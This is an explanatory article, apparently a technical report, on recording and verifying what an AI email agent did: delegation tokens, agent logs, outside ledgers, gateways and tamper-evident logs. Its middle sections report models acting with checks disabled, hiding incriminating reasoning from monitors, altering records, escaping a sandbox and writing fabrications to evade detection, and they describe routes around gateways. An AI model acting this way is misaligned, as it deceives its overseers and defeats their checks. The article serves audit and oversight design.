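South and colleagues recommend using fixed rules for common cases and asking the user about rare or sensitive ones, though they acknowledge that it is hard to sort actions into these groups. Hanna's company could reasonably approve routine replies in batches and require individual approval for anything that creates an obligation. This would be easier if the agent accepted prices in an ordering system with a separate "accept price" operation. The system could then require approval each time the agent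 used that operation, without having to interpret an email.

### When permission ends

Hanna may withdraw her permission while the agent is working. Suppose the agent exchanges its token at 15:55 for one that expires at 16:55, and Hanna disconnects the agent at 16:00. At 16:12 the mail server receives the new token, finds it valid and sends the email. The log would show the email as properly authorized, even though Hanna had withdrawn her permission twelve minutes earlier.

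This can happen because, under RFC 8693, an exchange doesn't closely tie the new token to the old one. Jones and colleagues say it may be desirable to pass on news of a revocation, but leave this to each implementation. Transaction tokens can also outlive the token that the gateway exchanged for them, if the token service's policy allows it. For exchanges between companies, Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the second company's server against issuing refresh tokens, which are credentials for obtaining new access tokens. With a refresh token from the supplier, Hanna's agent could keep using the ordering system after her company had cut off its access.

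Short-lived tokens limit the damage. If the exchanged token had lasted five minutes, it would have expired at 16:00. A service can also subscribe to warnings under the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). DeCock explains that systems use CAEP to notify one another of events such as a revoked session, so that they can cut off access before a token expires. But the mail server has to receive the warning and act on it in time, and a warning that arrived at 16:13 would be too late.

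An investigator needs the time of the withdrawal as well as the token. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose recording every change in an agent's permissions, including grants, approvals, narrowing, revocation and expiry. These records, read in order, would show what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. In Hanna's case, they would show that she had withdrawn permission by 16:12 and that the mail server was still accepting the old token, so nobody could fairly say she had left the agent switched on.

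### Actions with no user present

Some agents work at night, on a timer or whenever a message arrives. OAuth has always allowed continued access while the user is absent, which South and colleagues describe as one of its key requirements. RFC 8693 permits a refresh token for such cases. A delegation token issued at 03:00 can therefore correctly name Hanna and her agent, even though she was asleep and had not approved anything since March.

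An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf. The subject of the transaction token is then the agent itself, according to an earlier version of Raut's draft, published by the IETF. This record is more accurate for an agent that serves a whole department, since no particular person asked for the action. But the company then has to record elsewhere who set the agent up and who is responsible for it.

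The transaction token draft also permits a riskier practice, in which a program inside the company impersonates a specific user to start a transaction. The program chooses the user from information available to it. As evidence of the user's identity, it may submit a statement that it signed itself, or even an unsigned one. The token service has to authenticate the program and decide whether it may have such a token, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave the policy for that decision to each company. The resulting token can have Hanna as its subject even though she did nothing to start the transaction.

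An investigator can get a clue from the required claim naming the program that requested the token. If that program is a scheduler rather than the gateway that handles Hanna's requests, she probably didn't start the transaction herself. It would be better to have a field that records what triggered the action (a person, a timer or an incoming message) and a reference to the standing permission that covered it. For an email sent at 03:00, the entry could name the agent as the actor, the supplier's message as the trigger, and the permission that Hanna gave in March.

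## Recording actions from outside the agent

The mail server wrote the log entries in most of the examples so far. It is one of six places where Hanna's company could get a record of what her agent did:

| Recorder | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | Whatever is in the model's context, including its stated reasons | Anything that never entered the context | The model, and anyone whose text it reads |
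| Harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | Whatever its code doesn't save | The machine's administrator, and often the agent |
| Tool gateway | Each call that passes through it, with the arguments and the decision | Calls that take another route | The gateway's administrator |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | The purpose of an action, and anything on another machine | The machine's administrator |
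| Model provider | Every request to the model and every reply | Whether the harness did what the model asked | The provider |
| Receiving service | The request it received and the outcome | What led to the request | The service's administrator |

In these invented entries, four of the six recorders have logged the 16:12 email, and the harness has only the earlier draft:

```
harness           16:09:14  save_draft  to=sales@supplier.example
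model provider    16:12:05  reply requests send_email  to=sales@supplier.example
gateway           16:12:06  agent/7f3d9a2e  send_email  to=sales@supplier.example  allowed
operating system  16:12:06  process 4121 connected to 10.0.4.7, sent 6212 bytes
mail server       16:12:07  account=hanna  agent=agent/7f3d9a2e  action=send
```

The model output a request to send the email, the gateway allowed it, and the harness log is missing an entry. If the provider's copy had contained only a request to save a draft, an investigator would instead suspect the harness or another program that had the agent's credential. No single log would be enough to tell these cases apart.

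### What agents report about themselves

AI developers publish some evidence on how honest their models are, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results depend on which tasks the developer tested or monitored, so Hanna's company can't assume they hold for its mailbox agent.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for its model Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model acted with checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. If the same rate held elsewhere, a company whose agents produced a million responses a day would see fewer than 100 such cases daily. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to make claims it knew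 were false.

Monitoring can also miss problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI found Astra much harder to monitor than earlier models and able to manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. An investigator should therefore treat a log of an agent's reasoning as another statement by the agent.

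Researchers at Anthropic have seen agents in simulated workplaces alter records and hide a code change. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that agents can do this but not how often they do. Even a low overall rate would offer little reassurance in a dispute, because people mostly dispute cases where something went wrong.

### Sixteen frameworks without an outside record

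The harness's log avoids some of these problems because ordinary code writes it during the run. Dai and colleagues studied how much someone who wasn't there can learn from such a log and how much of it they can check.

A review of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The three best kept append-only logs, but the frameworks wrote these logs themselves, and only one added a checksum.

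A language model did this reading and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators rechecked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample didn't include this property. The audit also excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. The result is therefore good evidence about open-source coding agents but weak evidence about other systems.

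A framework could easily add a hash chain, but that wouldn't expose entries that were false from the start. The coding tool aider was the harness in the 28 runs with a falsified record. In 14 of them it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification every time, because aider had computed it over the false record.

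Records can also lose content when no one interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its refusal. It dropped replies, for this reason or one other, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The entries that remain in such a record are accurate, but nothing in it shows that others are missing.

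SWE-agent had refused the missing calls, so the actions were attempted but not completed. An investigator may still need to know about them. If an agent tried to delete a folder and the harness refused only because the request was badly formatted, the attempt is good evidence of what the agent was doing. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or additions in 33 of 365 records that they had not altered, and nearly all of those 33 were SWE-agent's.

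### Readers who have only the record

The main experiment used five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. Three language models from different companies and a panel of people then read the records and answered questions about what the agent had done, what fault it was fixing and whether anyone had altered the record.

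The records were clearly useful. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. They were much worse at noticing alterations. The researchers took 115 records and changed one thing in a copy of each, by removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened:

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
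|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five clean records as altered. Sonnet 5 was probably the best overall, though it missed half of the alterations. It was also the model behind the agent in these runs, which may have helped it.

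Even Sonnet 5's 5% false-positive rate would be a problem in practice. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 records have been altered. At these rates, Sonnet 5 would flag about 5 of the 10 altered records and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Cruder alterations might be easier to notice, since the researchers had revised their method until another model could not pick out the altered copy in a side-by-side comparison.

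Missing replies were especially hard to detect. When asked whether a record was a faithful account, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply, 11 of the 14 with an invented sentence, and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it rejected honest records at least as often as altered ones. Sonnet 5 caught all 14 invented sentences when asked about faithfulness, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

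The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. The researchers labelled each passage that a model cited according to who had written it, and counted it as corroborated unless the agent had written it. The test is lenient because it accepts tool output that the harness itself recorded. By this count, 69% of Sonnet 5's citations were corroborated, while Sonnet 5 put the share at 87%. For Gemini the figures were 41% and 96%, and for DeepSeek 48% and 94%. A company that uses a language model to review its agents' logs shouldn't rely on that model to judge which parts to trust.

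### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a second record, which they call a ledger, that the harness could not write to. Every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they put recorders at those two points. All traffic with the model had to pass through a logging proxy, which copied every request and reply. Another recorder logged each process that started and each file that changed.

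Simple programs then compared the ledger with the harness's record. An omission check listed items in the ledger that were missing from the record. A fabrication check listed items in the record that had no counterpart in the ledger, including invented and rewritten text. Each log format needed a short set of rules for splitting the file into items, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

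The most convincing test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, with all the rules fixed before the first run. The checks caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The fabrication check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The omission check correctly reported missing items in 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped those calls. Seeing no false alarms in only 84 records is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

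Fixing the rules in advance mattered. In an earlier test on 115 pairs of records, the checks caught 109 alterations but also flagged 37 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and only one remained after the researchers extended the exemptions. A company that introduces such a comparison should expect to make similar adjustments for each harness it uses.

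The ledger needed both recorders. In 14 further runs, the researchers altered the harness to change failed test results into passes before they reached either the model or the record. The copy of the model's traffic then contained the same false results, but the process recorder had logged the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

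They also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to write 100 fabrications that would escape detection. The original check missed 35, all of which used the same loophole. A one-line repair after the first 50 attempts closed the loophole, and the repaired check caught all 50 fabrications in the second round. However, it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness, cline, where the original check had flagged none.

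A dishonest operator of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent works) could still rewrite the ledger, but the model provider's copies of the model calls are a safeguard against this. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. They checked only one provider, though, and an outside investigator would need the provider to have kept its copies and be willing to release them.

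The study covered short programming tasks under one operator. The ledger also misses the last tool output of each run, because the harness never sends it back to the model. If the harness alters that output in its own record, the ledger has only the exit code to check it against.

For Hanna's agent, the ledger would show whether the model had generated a request to send the email. But the mail server sends the email, and the process recorder can't monitor that server, so the company would also need the server's log. The ledger doesn't record who authorized the email either, so that information has to come from the token or the authorization server.

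### What a gateway costs

A gateway is easier to add to an ordinary company's systems than a research sandbox is. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, which sits between the model's decision to call a tool and the tool. Aegis scans the arguments of each call, applies the company's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It logs the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision, and signs the entries.

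Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, 50 calls would add less than half a second in total, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds for a gateway from his own company. At that rate, 50 calls would add less than three seconds, which few users would notice.

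*Governed MCP* (2026) puts the checks and the log inside the operating system, where writing one log entry took 0.73 microseconds. That time excludes the checks, one of which runs a language model, so it isn't directly comparable to Aegis's time, which is thousands of times longer. Almost all the delay a gateway adds comes from checking calls and sending them over a network, rather than from logging.

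Mistaken decisions are probably a bigger problem than delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 2.6%. The harmless calls were also routine, such as database queries and file reads, and a company's unusual but legitimate tasks might trigger more false alarms. If someone has to review each false alarm, an agent that makes 500 harmless calls a day would create about six reviews a day at the measured rate. A company that wants only the record can avoid this by having the gateway log calls without blocking any.

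Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the tests, but the testers had selected them, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would block other attacks.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis's log is weak on responsibility. It identifies the session and the program that made the call, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind the call. A gateway could fill part of this gap by copying the subject and actors from the delegation token into each entry.

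*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, gives another example of why the log needs each call's arguments. One tool sets how many copies of a program are running, and setting the number to zero shuts the program down. The design's gateway also stores a hash of each tool's description when the company approves it. An investigator could use the hash to check whether the description of "send_email" was the same in October as in March.

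### Actions that go around the gateway

A gateway can log only the calls that reach it. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to bypass the gateway and contact the mail server directly. It may do this without intending to hide anything, because a short script is the quickest way to finish the job.

Some gaps come from the gateway's own design. *AEGIS* (2026), a different system from the one of the same name that Nian and colleagues describe, checks the details of each call against limits set for the tool being called. If it has no stored description of the tool, it treats the call as outside the scope of its rules. A gateway should at least log such calls, because a company knows least about its new tools.

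*ElephantBroker* (2026) uses more than one recorder. One runs inside the agent's software and intercepts tool calls. Another sits between the agent and the model, where it can catch tool requests in the model's replies even if they bypass the first. The second recorder helps when the agent's software fails to report a call, but it helps less when the model writes a script, because the reply may contain only a request to run a file, and the script's later actions never pass through the model.

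Closing the other routes is more reliable. Dai and colleagues confined each of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of them. Hanna's company could do something similar by giving the mail credential to the gateway instead of the agent. The agent could still write a script, but the mail server would refuse it.

Such barriers can fail. Anthropic reports that an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, and reading files is not the same as altering a log. But the incident is a good reason to copy log entries to another machine as soon as the recorder writes them.

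The company can also look for actions that bypassed the gateway. Each night, a program could compare the mail server's list of emails from the agent with the gateway's list. Any email that appears only on the server's list bypassed the gateway. But if the agent sent an email through Hanna's browser, the server would log it under her name alone and the comparison would miss it. Finding no unmatched emails is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't prove that every action went through the gateway.

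### The gap in Copilot's audit log

The service that receives an action is often the best place to record it, but its log can be incomplete too. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, reads a user's files to answer questions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record of each exchange includes references to the files Copilot accessed.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file while the audit log showed no access to it, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He found the fault by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. He then found that a user could cause it with a small change to the request, so an employee about to leave for a competitor could have read files without the log recording it.

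According to the replies Korman quotes, Microsoft's security team classified the fault as "important" and told him a full fix would be out on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because the fix would reach customers automatically. On a call on 14 August, it told him it had no plans to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the log listed the files correctly in a test after the fix.

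The gap was therefore real, and Microsoft closed it. The number of affected records is much less certain. Korman thinks that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August probably has an incomplete log, but he infers this from how easily he ran into the fault. heise's *AI assistant* adds that Michael Bargury, who runs an AI security company, had described the problem at a conference in August 2024, so the gap may have been open for at least a year.

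Microsoft's silence matters to investigators. *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced CVEs for flaws in Microsoft's cloud services, but the company reserves them for flaws it rates "critical". Korman accepts that the silence was consistent with this policy but thinks the policy is wrong. He has a good point about audit logs in particular, because customers needed to know that Copilot may have accessed a file even if logs from before the fix contain no record of it, although they didn't have to install anything.

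If a second system had also recorded file access, the gap might have been exposed much sooner. Korman notes that when Copilot opens a file, the log gets a Copilot entry instead of the usual file-access entry, by Microsoft's design. So if the Copilot entry left out the file, there was no ordinary entry to compare it with. The log came from outside the user's computer, but Microsoft ran the agent, the file store and the log, so the log wasn't independent of the agent the way the mail server is independent of Hanna's agent.

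Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the service failed to log four kinds of administrative change. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the new version without leaving a record of the changes.

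Microsoft confirmed the gap and had fixed it by early October. In November Datadog found that two of the four kinds of change were again missing from the log. In March 2026 Datadog was still seeing inconsistent logging, and Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

Datadog sells log monitoring, so it benefits from findings like this, but its method is easy to copy. Its researchers made each kind of change that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, waited 24 hours and checked which entries had appeared. Hanna's company could do the same with its mail server and gateway after every major update. One successful test wouldn't be enough, because two of Datadog's four events disappeared from the logs again after the fix.

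### From events to meaning

Even if every recorder works and the agent never bypasses the gateway, an investigator may struggle to work out what the entries mean. The operating system's entry for the 16:12 email records that a process sent 6,212 bytes to an address. The connection would normally be encrypted, so the entry would look the same whether the email accepted the price rise or refused it.

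The gateway's entry is easier to understand, but a single call can have many effects. If the agent asks to run the script `tidy.sh`, the gateway logs one command, while the operating system may log 300 deleted files. A reader needs both logs to learn that the command deleted the files, and neither shows whether Hanna had asked for old quotes to be cleared out.

Connecting the two logs can be difficult. A correlation identifier works between programs that support it, but the operating system doesn't attach one to a file deletion, so the investigator has to match entries by process and time. This becomes unreliable if two agents share a machine and an account. Running each agent under its own operating-system account makes the matching much easier. It doesn't help much with a script that an agent writes on Monday and a scheduler runs on Friday, because the investigator has to trace who created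 the file.

Logs that are close to the user's instructions can also lack the instructions. Microsoft's Copilot audit records contain identifiers for the prompt and the response, but the text is stored separately. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, explains that an investigator may find the user, the time and the files but no prompt. Either the text never reached Microsoft's compliance system, or the investigator doesn't have permission to read it. A company that uses Copilot should find out which applies before it has a dispute, since it can change a permission afterwards but can't recover text that never reached the system.

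The mail server has the text of the email about the price rise, so anyone with access can read what the company agreed to. Why the agent agreed is harder to establish. The best evidence would be the exact text the model received before it generated the request to send the email, and usually only the harness and the model provider have that.

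## Making changes to a log detectable

Even if the gateway at Hanna's company recorded the 16:12 email correctly, its administrator could open the log a week later and change `send_email` to `save_draft`. Suppose the log for that afternoon has eight entries:

```
1  15:58  read_message  from=sales@supplier.example
2  16:09  save_draft    to=sales@supplier.example
3  16:12  send_email    to=sales@supplier.example
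4  16:20  read_message  from=it@company.example
5  16:31  save_draft    to=it@company.example
6  16:40  send_email    to=it@company.example
7  16:52  read_message  from=post@courier.example
8  17:05  save_draft    to=post@courier.example
```

The company could protect entry 3 in several ways, which differ mainly in who would have to be dishonest for a change to go unnoticed.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

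Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can only reveal deletion, and that preventing it takes physical media such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

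Most append-only logs are databases whose software rejects edits. An administrator can get around that by exporting the log, changing an entry and loading the result into a new database. Nothing in the new copy would show that the entry had been changed.

A hash chain ties the entries together. Each link is a hash of the previous link and the new entry. Below, H is the hash function, e1 to e8 are the entries, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end:

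```
c1 = H(e1)
c2 = H(c1 || e2)
c3 = H(c2 || e3)
...
c8 = H(c7 || e8)
```

If the administrator edits entry 3, the stored c3 no longer matches it. Correcting c3 makes c4 wrong, and so on up to c8. But a short script can correct all six links in far less than a second, so the chain helps only a reader who has a copy of a link from before the edit. If Hanna's manager wrote down c8 on Tuesday evening, any later change to the eight entries would produce a c8 that doesn't match the manager's copy.

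### Signatures and keys that change

If the gateway signs c8 with its private key, the manager doesn't have to write anything down, because someone who edits entry 3 and recomputes the chain would also need that key to sign the new c8. But the gateway needs the key for every new entry, so an intruder who takes over the gateway can usually use the key too and re-sign the whole history.

The solution in Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) is to change the key after every entry. Before logging starts, the gateway shares a secret key, A1, with a trusted machine elsewhere, such as an auditor's server. For each entry, the gateway then does three things:

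1. It adds a link to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for that link. A MAC is a short tag that only someone with the key can compute or check.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, and permanently erases the old one.

An intruder who takes over at 17:10 finds only A9. They can compute A10 from it, but they can't feasibly reverse the hash to recover A3, so they can't produce a valid tag for an altered entry 3. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The auditor, who has A1, hashes it twice to get A3 and checks the tag.

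The intruder can still write anything from 17:10 on. They can also delete old entries, but they lack the keys to fill the gap, so the auditor will notice it when the log next arrives. If they break in after the gateway has written an entry but before it has erased that entry's key, they can alter that one entry.

Forward security works well against outsiders but less well in a dispute between companies. The auditor can compute every key from A1 and could forge any entry, so the supplier would have to trust the auditor. The gateway also has to erase its old keys, and an administrator who had secretly kept a copy of A1 could rewrite the whole log.

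### A tree of eight entries

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat whoever keeps the log as untrusted from the beginning. The keeper must prove on demand that an entry is still there and that the log has changed only by having entries added to the end. These proofs are very long with a hash chain, so Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it.

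The version here follows the rules in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. For the gateway's eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                      root
                 /            \
           h1234                h5678
          /     \              /     \
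       h12       h34        h56       h78
      /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
     |    |    |    |     |    |    |    |
     e1   e2   e3   e4    e5   e6   e7   e8
```

Each hash in the bottom row covers one entry, so h3 = H(0x00 || e3). Each hash above them covers a pair of hashes, so h34 = H(0x01 || h3 || h4). The one-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from pairs. Without them, someone could join h3 and h4 and pass the result off as an entry, because its hash would equal h34.

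**Proving that entry 3 is in the log.** Suppose the supplier already has the root and wants proof that the log contains the 16:12 email. The company sends entry 3 and three more hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The supplier computes:

```
h3    = H(0x00 || e3)
h34   = H(0x01 || h3 || h4)
h1234 = H(0x01 || h12 || h34)
root  = H(0x01 || h1234 || h5678)
```

If the result equals the root that the supplier already has, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown. To pass off a different entry 3, the company would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible. The supplier learns nothing about the other seven entries beyond their hashes.

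**Proving that the log only grew.** Suppose the supplier saved the root, h1234, at 16:20, when the log had four entries. At 17:05 the company shows the supplier the new root and has to prove that the first four entries haven't changed. The company only has to send h5678. The supplier computes H(0x01 || h1234 || h5678) and checks that this equals the new root.

This proof is unusually short because the first four entries exactly fill the left half of the tree. If the supplier had saved the root at six entries, the company would have to send three hashes, h1234, h56 and h78. The supplier would combine h1234 and h56 to get the old root, then combine all three to get the new root. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂(n) + 1 hashes, with log₂(n) rounded up.

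A tree with a million entries has about 20 levels of hashes below the root, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Proving that an entry is included takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a hash chain, the company would also have to send data for every later entry, half a million on average. Even with only a 32-byte hash for each, that would be 16 MB. Crosby and Wallach report that, in a log of 80 million events, their prototype proved a random event was included with about 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

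Hanna's company probably doesn't need a tree for its own checks. Her agent might produce a few tens of thousands of entries a year, and a laptop can recheck a chain of that length almost instantly. A tree would be useful if several outsiders checked the log regularly, or if the company wanted to show one of them a single entry.

The hash tree also lets an outsider check search results. Crosby and Wallach attach a label to each entry and combine the labels at every level above it. Suppose the gateway labels emails that leave the company, and only entry 3 has that label. Then h34, h1234 and the root have it too, but h4, h12 and h5678 do not. An auditor who asks for every outgoing email gets entry 3 with those three unlabelled hashes, which proves that no other entry has the label. The hashes cover the labels, so nobody can remove one later without changing the root. But the gateway has to label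 the entry correctly when it's logged.

The company could also use labels to decide which entries to delete. It might keep records of its agent reading messages for only one year, but keep records of it sending emails for six. With the labels in the tree, the company could prove that it had deleted only records of reading.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

Everything above depends on the supplier having the right root. A checkpoint is a signed statement from the log keeper that contains the root, the number of entries and usually the time. A witness is an outside party that collects checkpoints and verifies that each one extends the one before.

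At 17:05, a witness that already has the checkpoint for four entries would receive the new checkpoint and h5678. It would do the calculation described above, add its signature to the new checkpoint and discard the old one. The witness never sees an entry and needs to store only a few dozen bytes. From then on, anyone at the company who changes entry 3 can't produce a proof that links the witness's checkpoint to the altered log.

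Schneier and Kelsey had suggested a simpler arrangement, in which machines regularly send one another their latest link and record the links they receive in their own logs. An intruder on one machine would then have to rewrite the others' logs too. But this offers little protection against an administrator who runs all the machines.

A witness should therefore be someone who wouldn't help the company rewrite its log. Crosby and Wallach imagine accounting firms checking their customers' logs this way. They also stress that somebody has to do the checking, because a log keeper that knows a checkpoint will never be checked can safely falsify the entries it covers. It is enough if each checkpoint has some chance of being checked and at least one of the checkers is honest.

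### Cut-off logs, split views and false entries

An intruder who can't alter entry 3 can still delete it and every entry after it. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid log, and a reader without a later checkpoint can't tell that six entries are missing. A witness with the 17:05 checkpoint can, because the checkpoint shows that the log had eight entries. Entries written since the last checkpoint remain unprotected. The gateway should therefore send checkpoints on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened, so that the witness can detect when they stop. A closing entry also helps when a log is finished, because in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme an intruder can't forge one at an earlier point.

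The company itself could also keep two logs, showing its auditor one in which entry 3 is `send_email` and the supplier another in which it is `save_draft`. Each log would have its own root, and every proof within it would be valid. Cryptographers call this a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues admit that it defeats the checks in their specification, which is why users still have to trust each log to some extent.

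Readers can guard against a split view by comparing checkpoints directly or by relying on witnesses that refuse to sign two conflicting ones. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint only if at least q have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints then need at least 2q − n witnesses to sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. A threshold of four raises that number to three, but the company then can't get a checkpoint accepted while two witnesses are offline.

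Trees and witnesses can't detect an entry that was false before anyone sealed it. The harness's hash chain, for example, verified even though the records had been falsified. The company still needs an independent record to detect such entries. Frequent checkpoints help a little because they leave less time to falsify an entry after the email goes out, but they don't stop a program from writing a false entry immediately.

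### What the four integrity levels cover

The four-level scale from Nian and colleagues covers only part of this:

| Level | Whom it stops or exposes | Who can still change the log unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no protection | Nobody | Anyone who can write to the file |
| 1, append-only | Someone who deletes or reorders entries through the normal software | An administrator who can replace the storage |
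| 2, hash-chained | Someone who edits an entry but can't rewrite the later links | Anyone who can recompute the whole chain |
| 3, signed | Someone who recomputes the chain but lacks the key | Anyone who can use the key, including the company |

If the company has the signing key, level 3 allows less independent verification than Nian and colleagues claim. The supplier can verify that the company signed the log, but not that it signed only one version or that it hasn't recently changed the log and signed it again.

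The scale's top level is signing, so a log whose only key is on the gateway gets the same score as one with five outside witnesses. Adding a level 4 for logs with outside checkpoints would fix this. Most systems would improve even by reaching level 2, since Nian and colleagues found cryptographic protection of records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

### Certificate Transparency and cloud digests

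Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. A website's certificate comes from a certification authority, and if an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs. A log returns a signed timestamp as evidence that it accepted the certificate, and Chrome and Safari refuse certificates without one. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. If a log issues a timestamp but can't later prove that the certificate is in its tree, that is evidence of misconduct.

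RFC 9162, the specification by Laurie and colleagues, is an experimental second version. In the developer discussion *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), one developer points to working programs for the first version and for a newer interface called static-ct-api.

Certificate logs are public, but nobody would want to publish agent logs. Hanna's company could publish its checkpoints, but outsiders couldn't search the entries for mistakes the way website owners search certificate logs. Someone inside the company or an auditor with access would have to do that.

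Cloud providers offer a simpler version. CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in AWS accounts, produces a chain of digest files that customers can use to check whether anyone has altered their logs. This is useful if a customer suspects its own administrator of tampering. But *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that customers have to trust AWS, which is a problem when AWS is a party to the dispute. Digests from AWS alone would do little to resolve a dispute like the one over Kiro.

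### Receipts from an outside log

The IETF has generalised Certificate Transparency under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It published the architecture as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026 (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). An issuer signs a statement, such as a list of software components, and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature and checks the statement against its own admission rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt.

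The receipt is a signed proof that the statement is in the log, and anyone with the service's public key can check it offline. One example receipt in the IETF architecture has a log size of 8, a position of 7 (counting from 0) and three hashes. For the gateway's log, that would be the receipt for the 17:05 entry, with the hashes h7, h56 and h1234. The issuer can register a hash of a statement instead of its text, so the service needn't receive Hanna's email.

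Registration proves who made a statement, but not that it is true. Issuers can choose which statements to register, so under the architecture, readers should reject any that lack a receipt from a service they trust. The mail server at Hanna's company could apply this rule by sending an agent's email only if the gateway supplied a receipt for it, so an email that bypassed the gateway would not leave the company.

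The architecture requires a transparency service to show everyone with access the same sequence of statements, but leaves the details to each service's data structure. A receipt alone therefore doesn't rule out a split view.

SCITT is only partly finished. In August 2026 its programming interface, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, by Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), had passed the IETF's technical review and was waiting for publication. The working group's agenda for the IETF meeting in Vienna listed several new use cases and 23 minutes on the group's future. The architecture was written with software in mind, though it allows other uses. The proposals to apply it to agents are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed.

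Under *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the company that runs the agent signs the records and an independent custodian keeps the log. This makes sense for Hanna's company because neither party could rewrite an entry unnoticed without the other's help.

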